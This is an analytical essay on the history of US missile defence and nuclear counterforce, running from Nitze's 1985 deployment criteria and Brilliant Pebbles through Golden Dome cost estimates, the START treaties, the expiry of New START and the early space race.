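Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior adviser on arms control, set conditions for deployment in a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985. A defence had to meet three:

- It had to be effective.
- It had to survive an attack on itself, because otherwise it would invite one.
- It had to be "cost-effective at the margin", with a cost-exchange ratio below 1.

Time quoted Nitze as saying that if the technology fell short, "we are not about to deploy them". His criteria matched the strict sense of "feasible" and added survivability.

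Nitze also had a diplomatic purpose. Arms Control Wonk (2010) explains that he and Secretary of State George Shultz needed such criteria to put deep cuts in nuclear weapons first. According to *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of a Nitze biography, he wanted to connect Reagan's vision of a world without nuclear weapons to a gradual shift from offence to defence.

Brilliant Pebbles was the best candidate for meeting the criteria. It was a swarm of small interceptors that would each orbit alone, so that an attacker could not destroy several with one shot. Official reviews in 1989 found the concept feasible with available technology. In 1990 the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller argued that it was also cost-effective at the margin, but Richard Garwin, another weapons physicist, disputed this.

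Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, have reused Canavan and Teller's method, which shows where the two sides parted. Satellites in low orbit keep moving, so most of them are over the wrong part of the world when a missile takes off. Suppose the satellites are spread over a band of the Earth that reaches latitude $L$ north and south. The area of that band is $4\pi R_E^2\sin L$, where $R_E$ is the Earth's radius. Only satellites within some distance $r$ of the launch site can reach the missile in time, and they occupy an area of $\pi r^2$. To have one interceptor in range for each of $n$ missiles launched together, the defender needs

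$$N = 4n\sin L\left(\frac{R_E}{r}\right)^2,\qquad r = v\,(t_b-t_r)+R_p$$

satellites. Here $v$ is the interceptor's speed, $t_b$ is the time from launch until an interception comes too late, $t_r$ is the time the defender takes to detect the missile and fire, and $R_p$ is the radius of the launch area.

Because $r$ is squared, halving the time available roughly quadruples the number of satellites needed. Canavan and Teller allowed 600 seconds to stop an SS-18. Lair and colleagues put its burn time at 245 to 264 seconds and add 100 seconds for the release of most of its warheads. If interceptors fly at six kilometres a second and the defender takes 30 seconds to react, this correction alone roughly triples the number of satellites. Garwin pointed out that Moscow could build missiles that burned for only 100 seconds, with about 5 per cent extra weight. The defender would need more than fifty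 times as many satellites against those missiles as it would with 600 seconds available.

Brilliant Pebbles also did badly on survivability. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended Pebbles at about a fortieth of their cost. So even if engineers could build the system, it was not feasible against an opponent free to respond.

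### Reykjavik

In October 1986 Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik. Gorbachev offered to halve long-range nuclear forces and to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe. Over two days they went on to discuss abolishing all ballistic missiles, and then all nuclear weapons, within ten years. In return, Gorbachev wanted both sides to stay in the 1972 treaty for those ten years and to keep research on space-based defences inside the laboratory. Reagan agreed to stay in the treaty for ten years but refused to confine the research to the laboratory, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

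Reagan turned down the largest arms reduction anyone had ever offered an American president to protect a defence that nobody knew how to build. The laboratory limit might not have slowed the programme much, since the physicists expected a decade of research anyway. He committed to the defence well before there was evidence it would work, either because he believed it would or because he wanted it badly enough to take the risk.

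Reagan offered to share the finished system with Moscow, so a desire for superiority is a poor explanation of his refusal to limit the programme. Gorbachev did not believe him and remarked that the United States would not even share dairy equipment.

The lost bargain may have been less firm than it looked. Reagan had not cleared the abolition of ballistic missiles with the Joint Chiefs of Staff or with European allies, who relied on American nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet armies. Gorbachev also gradually dropped his condition. The two countries banned intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and agreed to cut long-range forces in 1991, while the American programme continued. Dodge (2020), in *Missile Defense Reckoning is Coming*, cites this as evidence against critics who had said that the United States could not have both missile defence and arms control.

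Dodge also argues that the programme persuaded Soviet leaders they could not compete, and so helped bring about reform and then collapse. This is much less certain, because Soviet scientists had worked out an "asymmetric response" of decoys, extra warheads and anti-satellite weapons that would have been far cheaper than a matching shield.

### A smaller enemy

The Soviet collapse removed the threat the programme was meant to counter. In 1991 the first President Bush redirected the programme towards stopping attacks of up to 200 warheads, whether launched by accident or by smaller states. That year Congress called for 100 interceptors at one site and explicitly excluded Brilliant Pebbles. In 1993 President Clinton's Defense Secretary, Les Aspin, cancelled Brilliant Pebbles and said he was "taking the stars out of Star Wars". By the end of the century the United States had spent more than $60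 billion on the programme without fielding a working system.

The successive plans became steadily smaller.

| Plan | Purpose | Interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Defense Initiative, phase 1 (1987) | Disrupt a Soviet first strike | About 1,000 on the ground and several thousand in space |
| Limited-strikes plan (1991) | Stop up to 200 warheads from any source | 750 on the ground, 1,000 in space |
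| Clinton's plans (late 1990s) | Stop 5 missiles at first, up to 20 later | 20, then 100, then 250 on the ground |
| System in service since 2004 | Stop a few missiles from North Korea or Iran | 5 at first, 44 later |

Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 and passed a bill requiring a missile defence of all fifty states by 2003. Clinton vetoed it, partly because it would have broken the ABM Treaty. He also cited a 1995 intelligence estimate that no new country would have a missile able to reach the mainland United States within 15 years. In 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld concluded that the estimate understated the threat. Weeks later North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. Congress then passed the National Missile Defense Act of 1999, which committed the country to a limited defence "as soon as is technologically possible".

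The original estimate proved right about the date, since North Korea did not test an intercontinental missile until 2017. But Congress had to act on what it knew in 1999, and the North Korean rocket had just surprised American intelligence.

The wording of the 1999 act made deployment depend on technical feasibility, and Clinton applied that standard. The new interceptor hit its target in October 1999, missed in January 2000 and failed again that July, when it did not separate from its booster. In September Clinton left the decision on deployment to the next president.

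### Leaving the treaty

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that his country was leaving the 1972 treaty. He said the treaty hindered the government's efforts to protect Americans against "terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". The withdrawal took effect six months later.

Bush argued that the enemy had changed. Mutual vulnerability had been tolerable with Moscow, but he did not want to extend it to North Korea, whose leaders might be reckless or might lose control of their weapons. Against a country that poor, the United States could also afford a cost-exchange ratio far above 1, spending much more to stop each missile than North Korea spent to add it.

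Acton (2021), in *The U.S. Exit From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, replies that the treaty was never the obstacle to missile defence. It allowed 100 interceptors in North Dakota, and he thinks those would have worked about as well as the ones that Bush and his successors installed. The argument has some merit, but CSIS notes that a site in North Dakota would have left parts of Alaska and Hawaii undefended, and Clinton's plan for Alaska already required changes to the treaty. Bush could perhaps have negotiated those changes, but he chose to be free of all the treaty's limits, including those on weapons at sea and in space.

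The technology had changed little since Clinton's deferral. The interceptor had hit its target twice more, in July and December 2001, for a total of three hits in five tests. The attacks of 11 September had frightened the public, although the hijackers used no missiles. The largest difference was that Bush had campaigned on building a defence. Clinton and Bush chose differently with nearly the same interceptor and nearly the same threat, and the domestic view explains this better than the defence claim does.

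In December 2002, days after another test had failed, Bush ordered the first interceptors into service by the end of September 2004. For this decision, "feasible" meant that the interceptor sometimes worked in tests and that Bush believed it would improve.

### Did withdrawal restart the arms race?

Acton argues that it did. In 2018 President Putin unveiled a long-range glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, and described them as answers to the American withdrawal. Russia had first tested the glider in about 2004. China has put several warheads on some of its missiles, and in 2021 it tested a weapon that entered orbit before releasing a glider.

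Dodge had already made the opposing case, concluding that countries arm for many reasons, some unrelated to American choices. Putin said in December 2001 that the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not threaten Russian security, and the next year the two countries agreed to cut their deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each.

Putin's statement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he justified it by saying that Russia had long had the means to overcome missile defences. Russia went on developing those means.

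A glider that manoeuvres under the reach of interceptors, or a missile that can fly over the South Pole to avoid American radars, makes little sense unless its owner is worried about defences. The size of an arsenal has more possible causes. The American general in charge of defending North America said in 2020 that China wanted its surviving weapons to get through after an American first strike. If so, Beijing fears American missiles as much as American interceptors. Even the Russian glider flew so soon after 2002 that it was probably under development before then. The withdrawal contributed to the competition, but Acton's evidence does not show that staying in the treaty would have prevented it.

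### What the United States built

The system began with five interceptors in Alaska in 2004. Each interceptor releases a device that steers into a warhead in space. By the end of 2008 the system had 24 interceptors, some of them in California. President Obama at first stopped at 30, but after a North Korean nuclear test in February 2013 his administration ordered 14 more, which brought the planned total to 44. Every administration from 2001 until Trump's second one said the system was meant for North Korea and Iran, not for Russia and China.

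By Acton's count in December 2021, the interceptors had hit their targets in 11 of 19 tests. If that rate held in a war and misses were independent, firing four interceptors at each missile would let about 3 per cent of the missiles through. The whole force could engage 11 missiles that way, and the chance that at least one got through would be roughly 30 per cent.

Acton expects real performance to be much worse. The crews in the tests knew what was coming, none of the targets flew as fast as a North Korean missile aimed at the mainland, and none of the tests included several long-range missiles at once or decoys shaped like real warheads. The only night test failed. The system might stop one or two simple missiles, so it is feasible in the first, technical sense for a very small attack, but nobody has shown that it can do more.

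### Golden Dome

On 27 January 2025, a week into his second term, President Trump ordered plans for a defence against missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", dropping the old distinction between North Korea and the great powers. He also ordered the development of space-based interceptors. In May he said that the system would cost $175 billion and be finished before he left office.

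As in 1983, the promise came before the design. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, gave the first public details in September 2026. The Pentagon plans to connect existing systems by 2028 to defend against attacks by smaller states and surprise attacks on national leaders. A second stage, due in 2035, would add new technology such as directed-energy weapons. The first stage is much closer to the policy of the past twenty years than to Trump's order.

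Space-based interceptors are the most expensive part. Lair and colleagues calculated how many the United States would need against three sets of missiles. For the figures below, they assumed interceptors that fly at four kilometres a second, a 30-second reaction time and one interceptor in range of each missile.

| Missiles to stop | Satellites | Initial cost | Yearly replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
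| 4 North Korean mobile missiles of a hypothetical fast-burning type | 5,646 | $24 billion | $4.9 billion |
| 110 Chinese missiles in one silo field | 27,319 | $118 billion | $23.5 billion |
| 34 Russian Sarmat heavy missiles | 2,646 | $11 billion | $2.3 billion |

The Russian row looks cheap because it allows an extra 100 seconds, and by then a Sarmat would have released most of its warheads. All three rows assume that each satellite costs $1.3 million to make, which Lair and colleagues call a best case. For comparison, Starlink, the largest constellation in orbit, has about 10,500 satellites.

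By these figures, each missile that China added to the same field would cost the United States about $1.1 billion in new satellites, far more than the missile itself would cost. If China shortened the burn time from 190 seconds to 100, the United States would need about 130,000 satellites by the same formula. A missile in a distant field would be cheaper to counter because other satellites would already be overhead. China would therefore do best to concentrate its launches. Under any of these assumptions, a space layer aimed at China fails Nitze's third criterion.

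### What it would cost and who will pay

Guetlein put Golden Dome's cost at $185 billion in March 2026. Two months later the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system with the capabilities in Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. About $720 billion of that would pay for 7,800 satellites, enough to engage ten long-range missiles launched at nearly the same time. *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) lists the assumptions, including $22 million for each satellite and nearly 1,600 replacements a year.

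The two totals cover different periods and designs. Guetlein's covers ten years and a design that the Pentagon has kept largely secret. The Pentagon refused to brief the budget office, which had to estimate the cost of the system described in the order. Without interceptors in space, the estimate falls to $448 billion, according to Defense One (2026), but the system would no longer match the order. Even the full version "could be overwhelmed by a full-scale attack" from a major power, according to a passage quoted in DefenseScoop's *CBO estimates Golden Dome-like missile shield could cost $1.2T over 2 decades* (2026).

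In July 2025 Congress provided about $24 billion for Golden Dome, including $5.6 billion for space-based interceptors, through a special budget bill that the Senate could pass by simple majority. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $17.1 billion by the same route and only $398 million through the ordinary budget. The Senate's majority leader indicated in September 2026 that a second special bill was unlikely. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that in November Senate appropriators proposed adding $9.4 billion to the ordinary budget and demanded an independent cost estimate. They support the programme but object to how the Pentagon has funded it. According to Waterman's *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* (2026), the programme is also vulnerable because the public associates it with Trump personally.

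By late 2026 Golden Dome's testing had been mostly on the ground. The programme had committed all the money it had received and had run several tests of its command system. The first large tests checked software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Twelve contractors had passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests were planned for 2027.

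### Russia, China and the decision still to come

In a joint statement in May 2025, Russia and China called Golden Dome deeply destabilising. Much of what they could use against it already exists. Both have tested weapons that destroy satellites and have lasers that can blind them. In 2017 Russia tested a missile whose warheads each had their own small rocket, so that one interceptor could no longer stop them all after the main engines burned out. These programmes began before Golden Dome, so they cannot be reactions to it, but they show how cheaply Russia and China could react. Chinese officials and specialists have reportedly said that China would copy the Soviet "asymmetric response".

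Trump's 2025 order describes a defence that is "feasible" only in the loosest sense, that a leader says it will work. The first stage, a defence against small attacks, is arguably feasible in the technical sense. For the space layer, Guetlein has returned to something like Nitze's standard, telling Congress in April 2026 that if interception from space was "not affordable and scalable, we will not produce it".

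Since 1983, presidents have started missile defence programmes in the hope that they would work, but the United States has so far chosen not to deploy any that had to beat a major power's countermeasures. The decision on Golden Dome's space layer will show whether that pattern continues. Flight tests may not settle whether the layer would work against a major power, because the hard part is keeping up as a rival adds missiles. The defence analyst Todd Harrison, quoted in Defense One, argues that building prototypes "will not prove or disprove its ability to scale with the threat".

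## The search for nuclear advantage under arms control

The 1972 agreements limited interceptors but left the United States free to improve its counterforce, the ability to destroy enemy missiles before launch. American leaders would have seen little point in doing so if they had accepted mutual vulnerability, but would have tried hard if they wanted to move the competition to an area where the United States was stronger.

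### How one missile came to threaten several silos

In June 1970 the United States began to deploy Minuteman III, a missile whose three warheads could each hit a separate target. Such warheads are called MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). After the main engines burn out, a small final stage called the bus carries the warheads onward. It adjusts its speed and direction slightly, releases a warhead, adjusts again and releases the next. Over thousands of kilometres, these small differences carry the warheads to targets far apart.

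The Pentagon justified MIRVs mainly as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The 1972 treaty removed most of that need by capping Soviet interceptors. The programme survived because the air force also wanted to hit more Soviet military targets, and extra warheads were cheaper than the extra missiles it had asked McNamara to buy.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks could have stopped MIRVs before either side deployed them. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 to urge a mutual suspension of new strategic weapons. That month American negotiators proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, but it required on-site inspections, which Moscow had always refused. The Soviet delegation proposed a ban on making and deploying them but not on testing, so that Soviet engineers could catch up with the Americans, who had been testing since 1968. Neither government looked hard for a compromise.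 According to Cameron's *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), officials such as Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wanted to limit MIRVs, while others, including Defense Secretary Laird, wanted to protect the American lead.

The bargain view explains this failure only in part. Satellites cannot count the warheads inside a missile, so only inspectors could have checked a ban on deploying MIRVs. But each side could monitor the other's flight tests from outside its territory, and neither military would have relied on an untested MIRV. An early ban on flight tests would have been fairly easy to verify. By 1970 it would also have frozen an American lead, which gave Moscow a reason to refuse and Washington little reason to soften its terms.

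The missile agreement that accompanied the 1972 treaty therefore froze the number of launchers but not the number of warheads. Thomas Schelling, an economist who had helped found the theory of arms control, saw that this made the problem worse because each side could add warheads while the number of silos it had to hit stayed the same.

### The arithmetic of striking first

Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and a warhead has a 70 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If each missile carries one warhead, attacking makes little sense, because a country that fires 50 missiles destroys 35 on average, which leaves it with 50 missiles against 65.

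If each missile now carries three warheads, both countries start with 300. The attacker fires 67 missiles, enough to aim two warheads at every silo. Each silo has a $0.3^2$, or 9 per cent, chance of surviving. The defender keeps about nine missiles with 27 warheads, and the attacker keeps 33 missiles with 99. Either country could gain this advantage by firing first, so each has a reason to do so in a crisis.

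In general, the first warhead fired at a silo eliminates on average

$$p \times m$$

enemy warheads, where $p$ is its chance of destroying the silo and $m$ is the number of warheads on the missile inside. The attacker gains when the product is above 1. The Soviet SS-18, a heavy missile with ten warheads, was both a dangerous weapon and a tempting target, because at $p = 0.7$ a single American warhead could be expected to eliminate seven Soviet ones.

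The value of $p$ depends mostly on accuracy. A standard approximation is

$$p = 1 - 0.5^{(r/c)^2}$$

where $r$ is the distance within which the explosion would destroy the silo, and $c$ is the radius of the circle around the target in which half of the warheads land. If $r$ is 200 metres and $c$ is 400 metres, $p$ is only 16 per cent. Improving $c$ to 200 metres raises it to 50 per cent, and 100 metres raises it to 94 per cent. Because $r$ grows with the cube root of explosive power, an attacker who wanted the same improvement from a bigger bomb would need one 64 times as powerful.

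A successful attack on silos may not disarm the enemy. If each country in the example also has 200 warheads on submarines at sea, the attack leaves the defender with 227, enough to ruin the attacker. A disarming strike therefore requires finding the submarines too.

These calculations were much worse for Moscow than for Washington. By American estimates, in 1980 the Soviet Union had 75 per cent of its long-range warheads on land-based missiles and 20 per cent on submarines. The United States had 24 per cent on land-based missiles and 50 per cent on submarines.

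American debate in the late 1970s nevertheless focused on the danger to Minuteman. Paul Nitze, later Reagan's adviser, warned that the heavy Soviet missiles were creating a one-sided instability that could give Moscow a military and political victory. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) describes the American buildup that followed as largely a reaction to the Soviet programme. Soviet engineers were struggling to make their warheads accurate enough to destroy silos, but American officials did not know that. Fear of falling behind therefore explains some of what looks like a search for advantage.

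### Counterforce after 1972

American targeting policy increasingly focused on Soviet military forces. In January 1974 Nixon signed a directive that called for smaller, more selective nuclear attacks. In July 1980 Carter's Presidential Directive 59 put more emphasis on attacking Soviet forces and command posts, and on finding new targets during a war. In July 1985 Reagan ordered work "on an urgent basis" on the ability to attack mobile targets.

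These directives alone don't show that anyone expected to escape retaliation. A president who cannot protect American cities also has a reason to want limited options, because a threat to destroy every Soviet city is hard to believe when it would mean losing every American one. The weapons are better evidence. The air force fitted Minuteman with a more powerful and accurate warhead and developed the MX, a missile that could carry up to twelve warheads. The navy developed Trident II, a submarine-launched missile accurate enough to destroy silos.

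Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argue that the United States could track many Soviet submarines, which most strategists thought safe. At a certain depth, sound travels through the ocean for hundreds of miles with little loss of clarity, so the US Navy laid networks of underwater microphones and used them to direct its own submarines towards Soviet ones. Early Soviet missiles had short ranges, so the submarines that carried them had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach their firing positions. American submarines waited there and sometimes followed one for its whole patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the ones they were trailing.

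During the 1970s the Soviet Union built submarines whose longer-range missiles allowed them to stay close to home, under the protection of the Soviet fleet. Those waters were too shallow for long-range listening, so the American navy used ships that towed sensitive microphones and, reportedly, taps on Soviet undersea cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled being confident that the navy could do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines at very short notice.

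Mobile missiles were a newer problem. The Soviet Union deployed the truck-mounted SS-25 missile in 1985. According to a declassified official history, American planners wanted to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the mobile force. They hoped to intercept the crews' radio messages, map their usual routes, and cover the likely area with nuclear explosions. A stealthy drone would have watched the missiles continuously, but the Cold War ended before it was ready.

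Long and Green have much less direct evidence about mobile missiles than about submarines, because most of the records remain secret. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praised their research but expected sceptics to object to its frequent use of words such as "likely" and "could have". A more serious difficulty is Cameron's finding that, during the arms talks of the late 1980s, American officials said privately that they had "no ability to effectively target" Soviet mobile missiles and were unlikely to gain one soon.

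Domestic politics affected the pace of these programmes. In spring 1982, Secretary of State Alexander Haig told Reagan that a dramatic arms proposal would put him "on the side of the Angels" against the peace movement. That December the House voted to cut production money for the MX, and Congress relented only after a commission proposed combining a smaller MX force with a new mobile missile and a commitment to arms reductions. In Mahnken and Sarkar's roundtable, the political scientist Scott Sagan gives more weight to military bureaucracies than Green does, and Sarkar gives more to the defence industry. Service interests may well explain why particular weapons survived, but they explain less well why presidents from Nixon to the first Bush all supported better counterforce under very different public moods.

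### Did it ever amount to a usable first strike?

Soviet leaders took the threat seriously. In the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, former officials recalled that the high command regarded American missile fields as first-strike weapons. Cameron reports that by 1979 about 300 Soviet land-based missiles would have survived an American first strike, while American analysts thought 650 might survive. Soviet leaders could fear that their deterrent was weakening without expecting an attack, however. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles disputes the common story that a NATO exercise in November 1983 nearly led Moscow to strike first.

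Even by the lower Soviet figure, an American attack would have fallen far short of disarming the Soviet Union, because the 300 surviving missiles could still have devastated the United States. The Soviet Union had also learned to launch within minutes in a crisis, so many of the silos might have been empty when American warheads arrived. Long and Green claim that American intelligence was better than most experts believed, but take no position on whether an attack would have worked at any particular date.

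Late in the Cold War, Charles Glaser accepted that Soviet silos were becoming vulnerable but expected mobile missiles to make up for it. Robert Jervis gave a more general reason to doubt that counterforce could succeed. In a passage that *Variable MADness* quotes, he argued that two superpowers could each "deny the other long-term important advantages" by building up their own forces. The race between Soviet submarines and American microphones fits Jervis's argument well, since each American success led to a Soviet countermeasure.

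Presidents were also cautious in crises. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy had many times more long-range nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, a better position than any president would have after 1972. He still promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later wrote that leaders would recognise in advance that losing one city to a hydrogen bomb would be a catastrophic blunder. In 1974 Kissinger asked reporters, "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?", though he later blamed the remark on exhaustion. Boyd points out that such attitudes are inconsistent with American forces, since leaders treat a single terrorist bomb as intolerable but have paid for weapons whose use would risk far worse retaliation.

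The nuclear balance may have mattered even though leaders were cautious. Long and Green cite the historians Marc Trachtenberg and Francis Gavin, who found that Kennedy's administration believed it had a nuclear edge until late 1963 and made policy accordingly. Long and Green also suggest that counterforce could matter politically even if retaliation was nearly certain, because each side had to wonder whether the other believed it could win. Drawing on archives, Milne (2017) found that neither superpower ever concluded that mutual vulnerability was inescapable. This helps explain the spending, but a president who hoped to escape vulnerability eventually could still feel vulnerable in the meantime.

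### The treaties that cut weapons

Until 1987 the superpowers' agreements had only limited the growth of their nuclear forces. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed that December, eliminated all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft, where the United States was stronger. But the United States also gave up the Pershing II, an accurate missile based in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. It also accepted inspections on its own soil. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

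The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, followed in July 1991. It limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Cameron compares the terms with what each government had wanted in 1985.

| Issue | American position | Soviet position | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence and space weapons | No new limits | New limits in return for cuts in missiles | No new limits |
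| Heavy land-based missiles | Deeper cuts than for other weapons | No special cuts | Soviet force halved, from 308 to 154 |
| Sea-launched cruise missiles | No limits | Ban on ranges above 600 km | A separate pledge to deploy no more than 880 nuclear ones, with no verification |
| Air-launched cruise missiles | Allowed | Ban on ranges above 600 km | Allowed; a B-52 that could carry 20 counted as carrying 10 |
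| Mobile land-based missiles | Ban | Allowed | Allowed, with up to 1,100 warheads |

The counting rules also let both sides exceed 6,000 warheads. A Soviet analysis projected that the United States would deploy more than 8,300 and the Soviet Union about 7,400. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had explained the purpose of the American proposals to Reagan: "We want to affect their force structure."

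Gorbachev knew how uneven the terms were, and complained that American concessions were "just sunflower seeds". He accepted the terms partly because he needed to cut military spending and, by 1991, wanted Western aid. Like Jervis, he also thought that small nuclear advantages did not matter while both sides could retaliate, and this helped make possible the treaty that Cameron presents as a triumph for American advantage.

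The terms also benefited the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders would have been most tempted to fire the SS-18 early in a crisis, so halving the SS-18 force made a crisis safer for everyone. Some Soviet diplomats wanted to move away from such missiles for that reason. Two months after signing the treaty, President Bush took nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles off American ships and submarines, although his negotiators had spent years refusing to limit them. The negotiators had mainly wanted to protect the conventionally armed versions, which the United States had just used against Iraq.

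A second treaty, in 1993, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles while allowing them on submarines, but it never took effect. The United States later cut its land-based missiles to one warhead each anyway. Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon official, told Trachtenberg and colleagues that Russia did not do the same. The American cut was real restraint, but it gave up little because the United States kept most of its missile warheads at sea.

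### The end of New START

New START, which took effect in February 2011, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to keep to the limits. In September 2025 it offered to observe them for another year after the treaty expired, without verification. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, he apparently did not respond before the deadline.

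New START expired on 5 February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Nuclear Treaty's End Jolts Arms Control Debate* (2026) reports that Trump rejected an extension that day, called the treaty a badly negotiated deal that was being "grossly violated", and asked for a new one. His administration wanted China included, but China has long resisted, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller.

On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Putin said their declaration contained no ambitious goals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). By December there were still no negotiations on limits, as the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without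 Limits* judged that Washington and Moscow seemed poised to deploy more weapons.

The bargain view can explain part of the decision to let the limits lapse, since nobody had inspected a Russian base for almost six years. The advantage view can explain it too, because the treaty restrained the United States while China built freely. But Washington would have given up little by keeping the limits for one more year, and letting them lapse also freed Russia. The Federation of American Scientists also mentions cuts to the government offices that would have to negotiate and carry out a successor treaty, which neither view predicts.

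### What "accepting vulnerability" meant in practice

The dispute over mobile missiles best reveals the American search for advantage under arms control. Strategists who valued stability wanted both sides to have missiles that could survive an attack, and American officials admitted in private that mobile missiles were much more survivable than those in silos. The United States still tried to ban mobile missiles. It cited the real difficulty of counting them, but its officials also disliked them because American forces could not hit them. Washington finally allowed them on condition that they stayed in small areas and that Moscow gave notice before dispersing them, which made them easier both to count and to find.

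The United States also kept seeking counterforce capability as it cut its arsenal. General Colin Powell told the Senate that under START I, better weapons would preserve "approximately the same levels of damage and target coverage". Lieber and Press (2017) point out that engineers were making weapons more accurate while negotiators reduced the number of targets. Each policy can be defended as stabilising, but together they make a disarming strike easier.

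American leaders accepted that the United States would be vulnerable in any crisis they might face, and they signed treaties on that basis. But vulnerability was not their goal, and they kept funding ways to reduce it even when their own officials doubted that these would work. Under the defence claim, the United States should escape vulnerability when it can. Its conduct after 1972 suggests a stronger drive, encouraged by the armed services and their suppliers, to keep trying even when escape was probably impossible.

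## The space race and the limits placed on weapons in orbit

In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing an astronaut on the moon, which had little direct military use. Six years later the United States joined a treaty that bans nuclear weapons from orbit. The claim that the country races for technologies that promise decisive advantage can explain the moon race only if American leaders expected such an advantage from it. Kennedy's advisers wrote mostly about prestige. They were also working amid alarm about Soviet missiles, which was based on estimates that turned out to be badly wrong.

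### Why Sputnik did not worry Eisenhower

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. It weighed about 180 pounds and sent out a regular beep. The launch shocked the American public, but Ryan and Keeley show in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* that President Eisenhower had known for years that it might happen. Intelligence analysts told him in December 1955 that Moscow could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 they said it could do so before the end of that year.

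Eisenhower's advisers had also told him that being first would matter. In May 1955 Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to Eisenhower, called the satellite "a race that we cannot afford to lose" because of the prestige at stake. A few months later the administration nevertheless chose the navy's Vanguard rocket, which would carry better instruments but would not be ready before 1958. The army's proposal used the existing Redstone missile and could have flown a year earlier. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *What Eisenhower Did Not Reveal*, the army's rocket team under Wernher von Braun could have launched a satellite in January 1957, but Eisenhower forbade it.

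Eisenhower did not want a satellite to slow work on long-range missiles or expose military technology. He also wanted a legal precedent for flying satellites over other countries without their permission. If governments accepted a scientific satellite overhead, they would find it harder to object to one with a camera. Sputnik then set that precedent by passing over the United States and much of the rest of the world.

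Eisenhower knowingly gave up a good chance of winning a race for prestige while pressing ahead with missiles and spy satellites. This fits the racing claim well, since he competed where he saw military value. It also shows the moon race was not inevitable, because a president with different priorities had already declined a similar contest.

### What the public alarm produced

Five days after the launch, Eisenhower told reporters that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", but few believed him. The Eisenhower Library explains that people widely assumed a country able to launch a satellite could probably also hit the United States with nuclear missiles. They were right about the technology, because the rocket that carried Sputnik was the intercontinental missile the Soviet Union had first tested successfully that August. But the missile was too unwieldy to deploy in large numbers,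 and Eisenhower could not discuss the secret flights over Soviet territory that were helping him follow the programme.

In November 1957 the Soviet Union launched a second, much heavier satellite with a dog aboard, and in December an American Vanguard rocket exploded on its launch pad in front of television cameras. The army's team put up the first American satellite on 31 January 1958.

In February 1958 the Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA, to run advanced military research, including space projects that the services were fighting over. Congress created NASA, a civilian space agency, in July. The National Defense Education Act, which became law in September, provided student loans and money for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages. The government also started or sped up about a dozen programmes for long-range attack at the same time,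 according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

Shanahan (2014), in *Eisenhower's Parallel Track*, argues that Eisenhower's space policy was not a reaction to Sputnik. This fits the satellite programme, which dated from 1955, but it fits less well with the new agencies and the education law that followed Sputnik. Eisenhower had learned little from the launch, so the timing of these measures supports the domestic view, in which races follow public shocks.

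### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Sputnik followed an earlier scare over Soviet bombers. At an air display in Moscow in 1955, the same ten Bison bombers seem to have flown past several times in different formations. Observers thought they had seen at least 20, and analysts inferred that up to 40 might be in service. In March 1956, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears, another long-range bomber, by the middle of 1959. The Soviet Union actually built fewer than 100 Bisons in all and kept about 100 Bears in service, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*.

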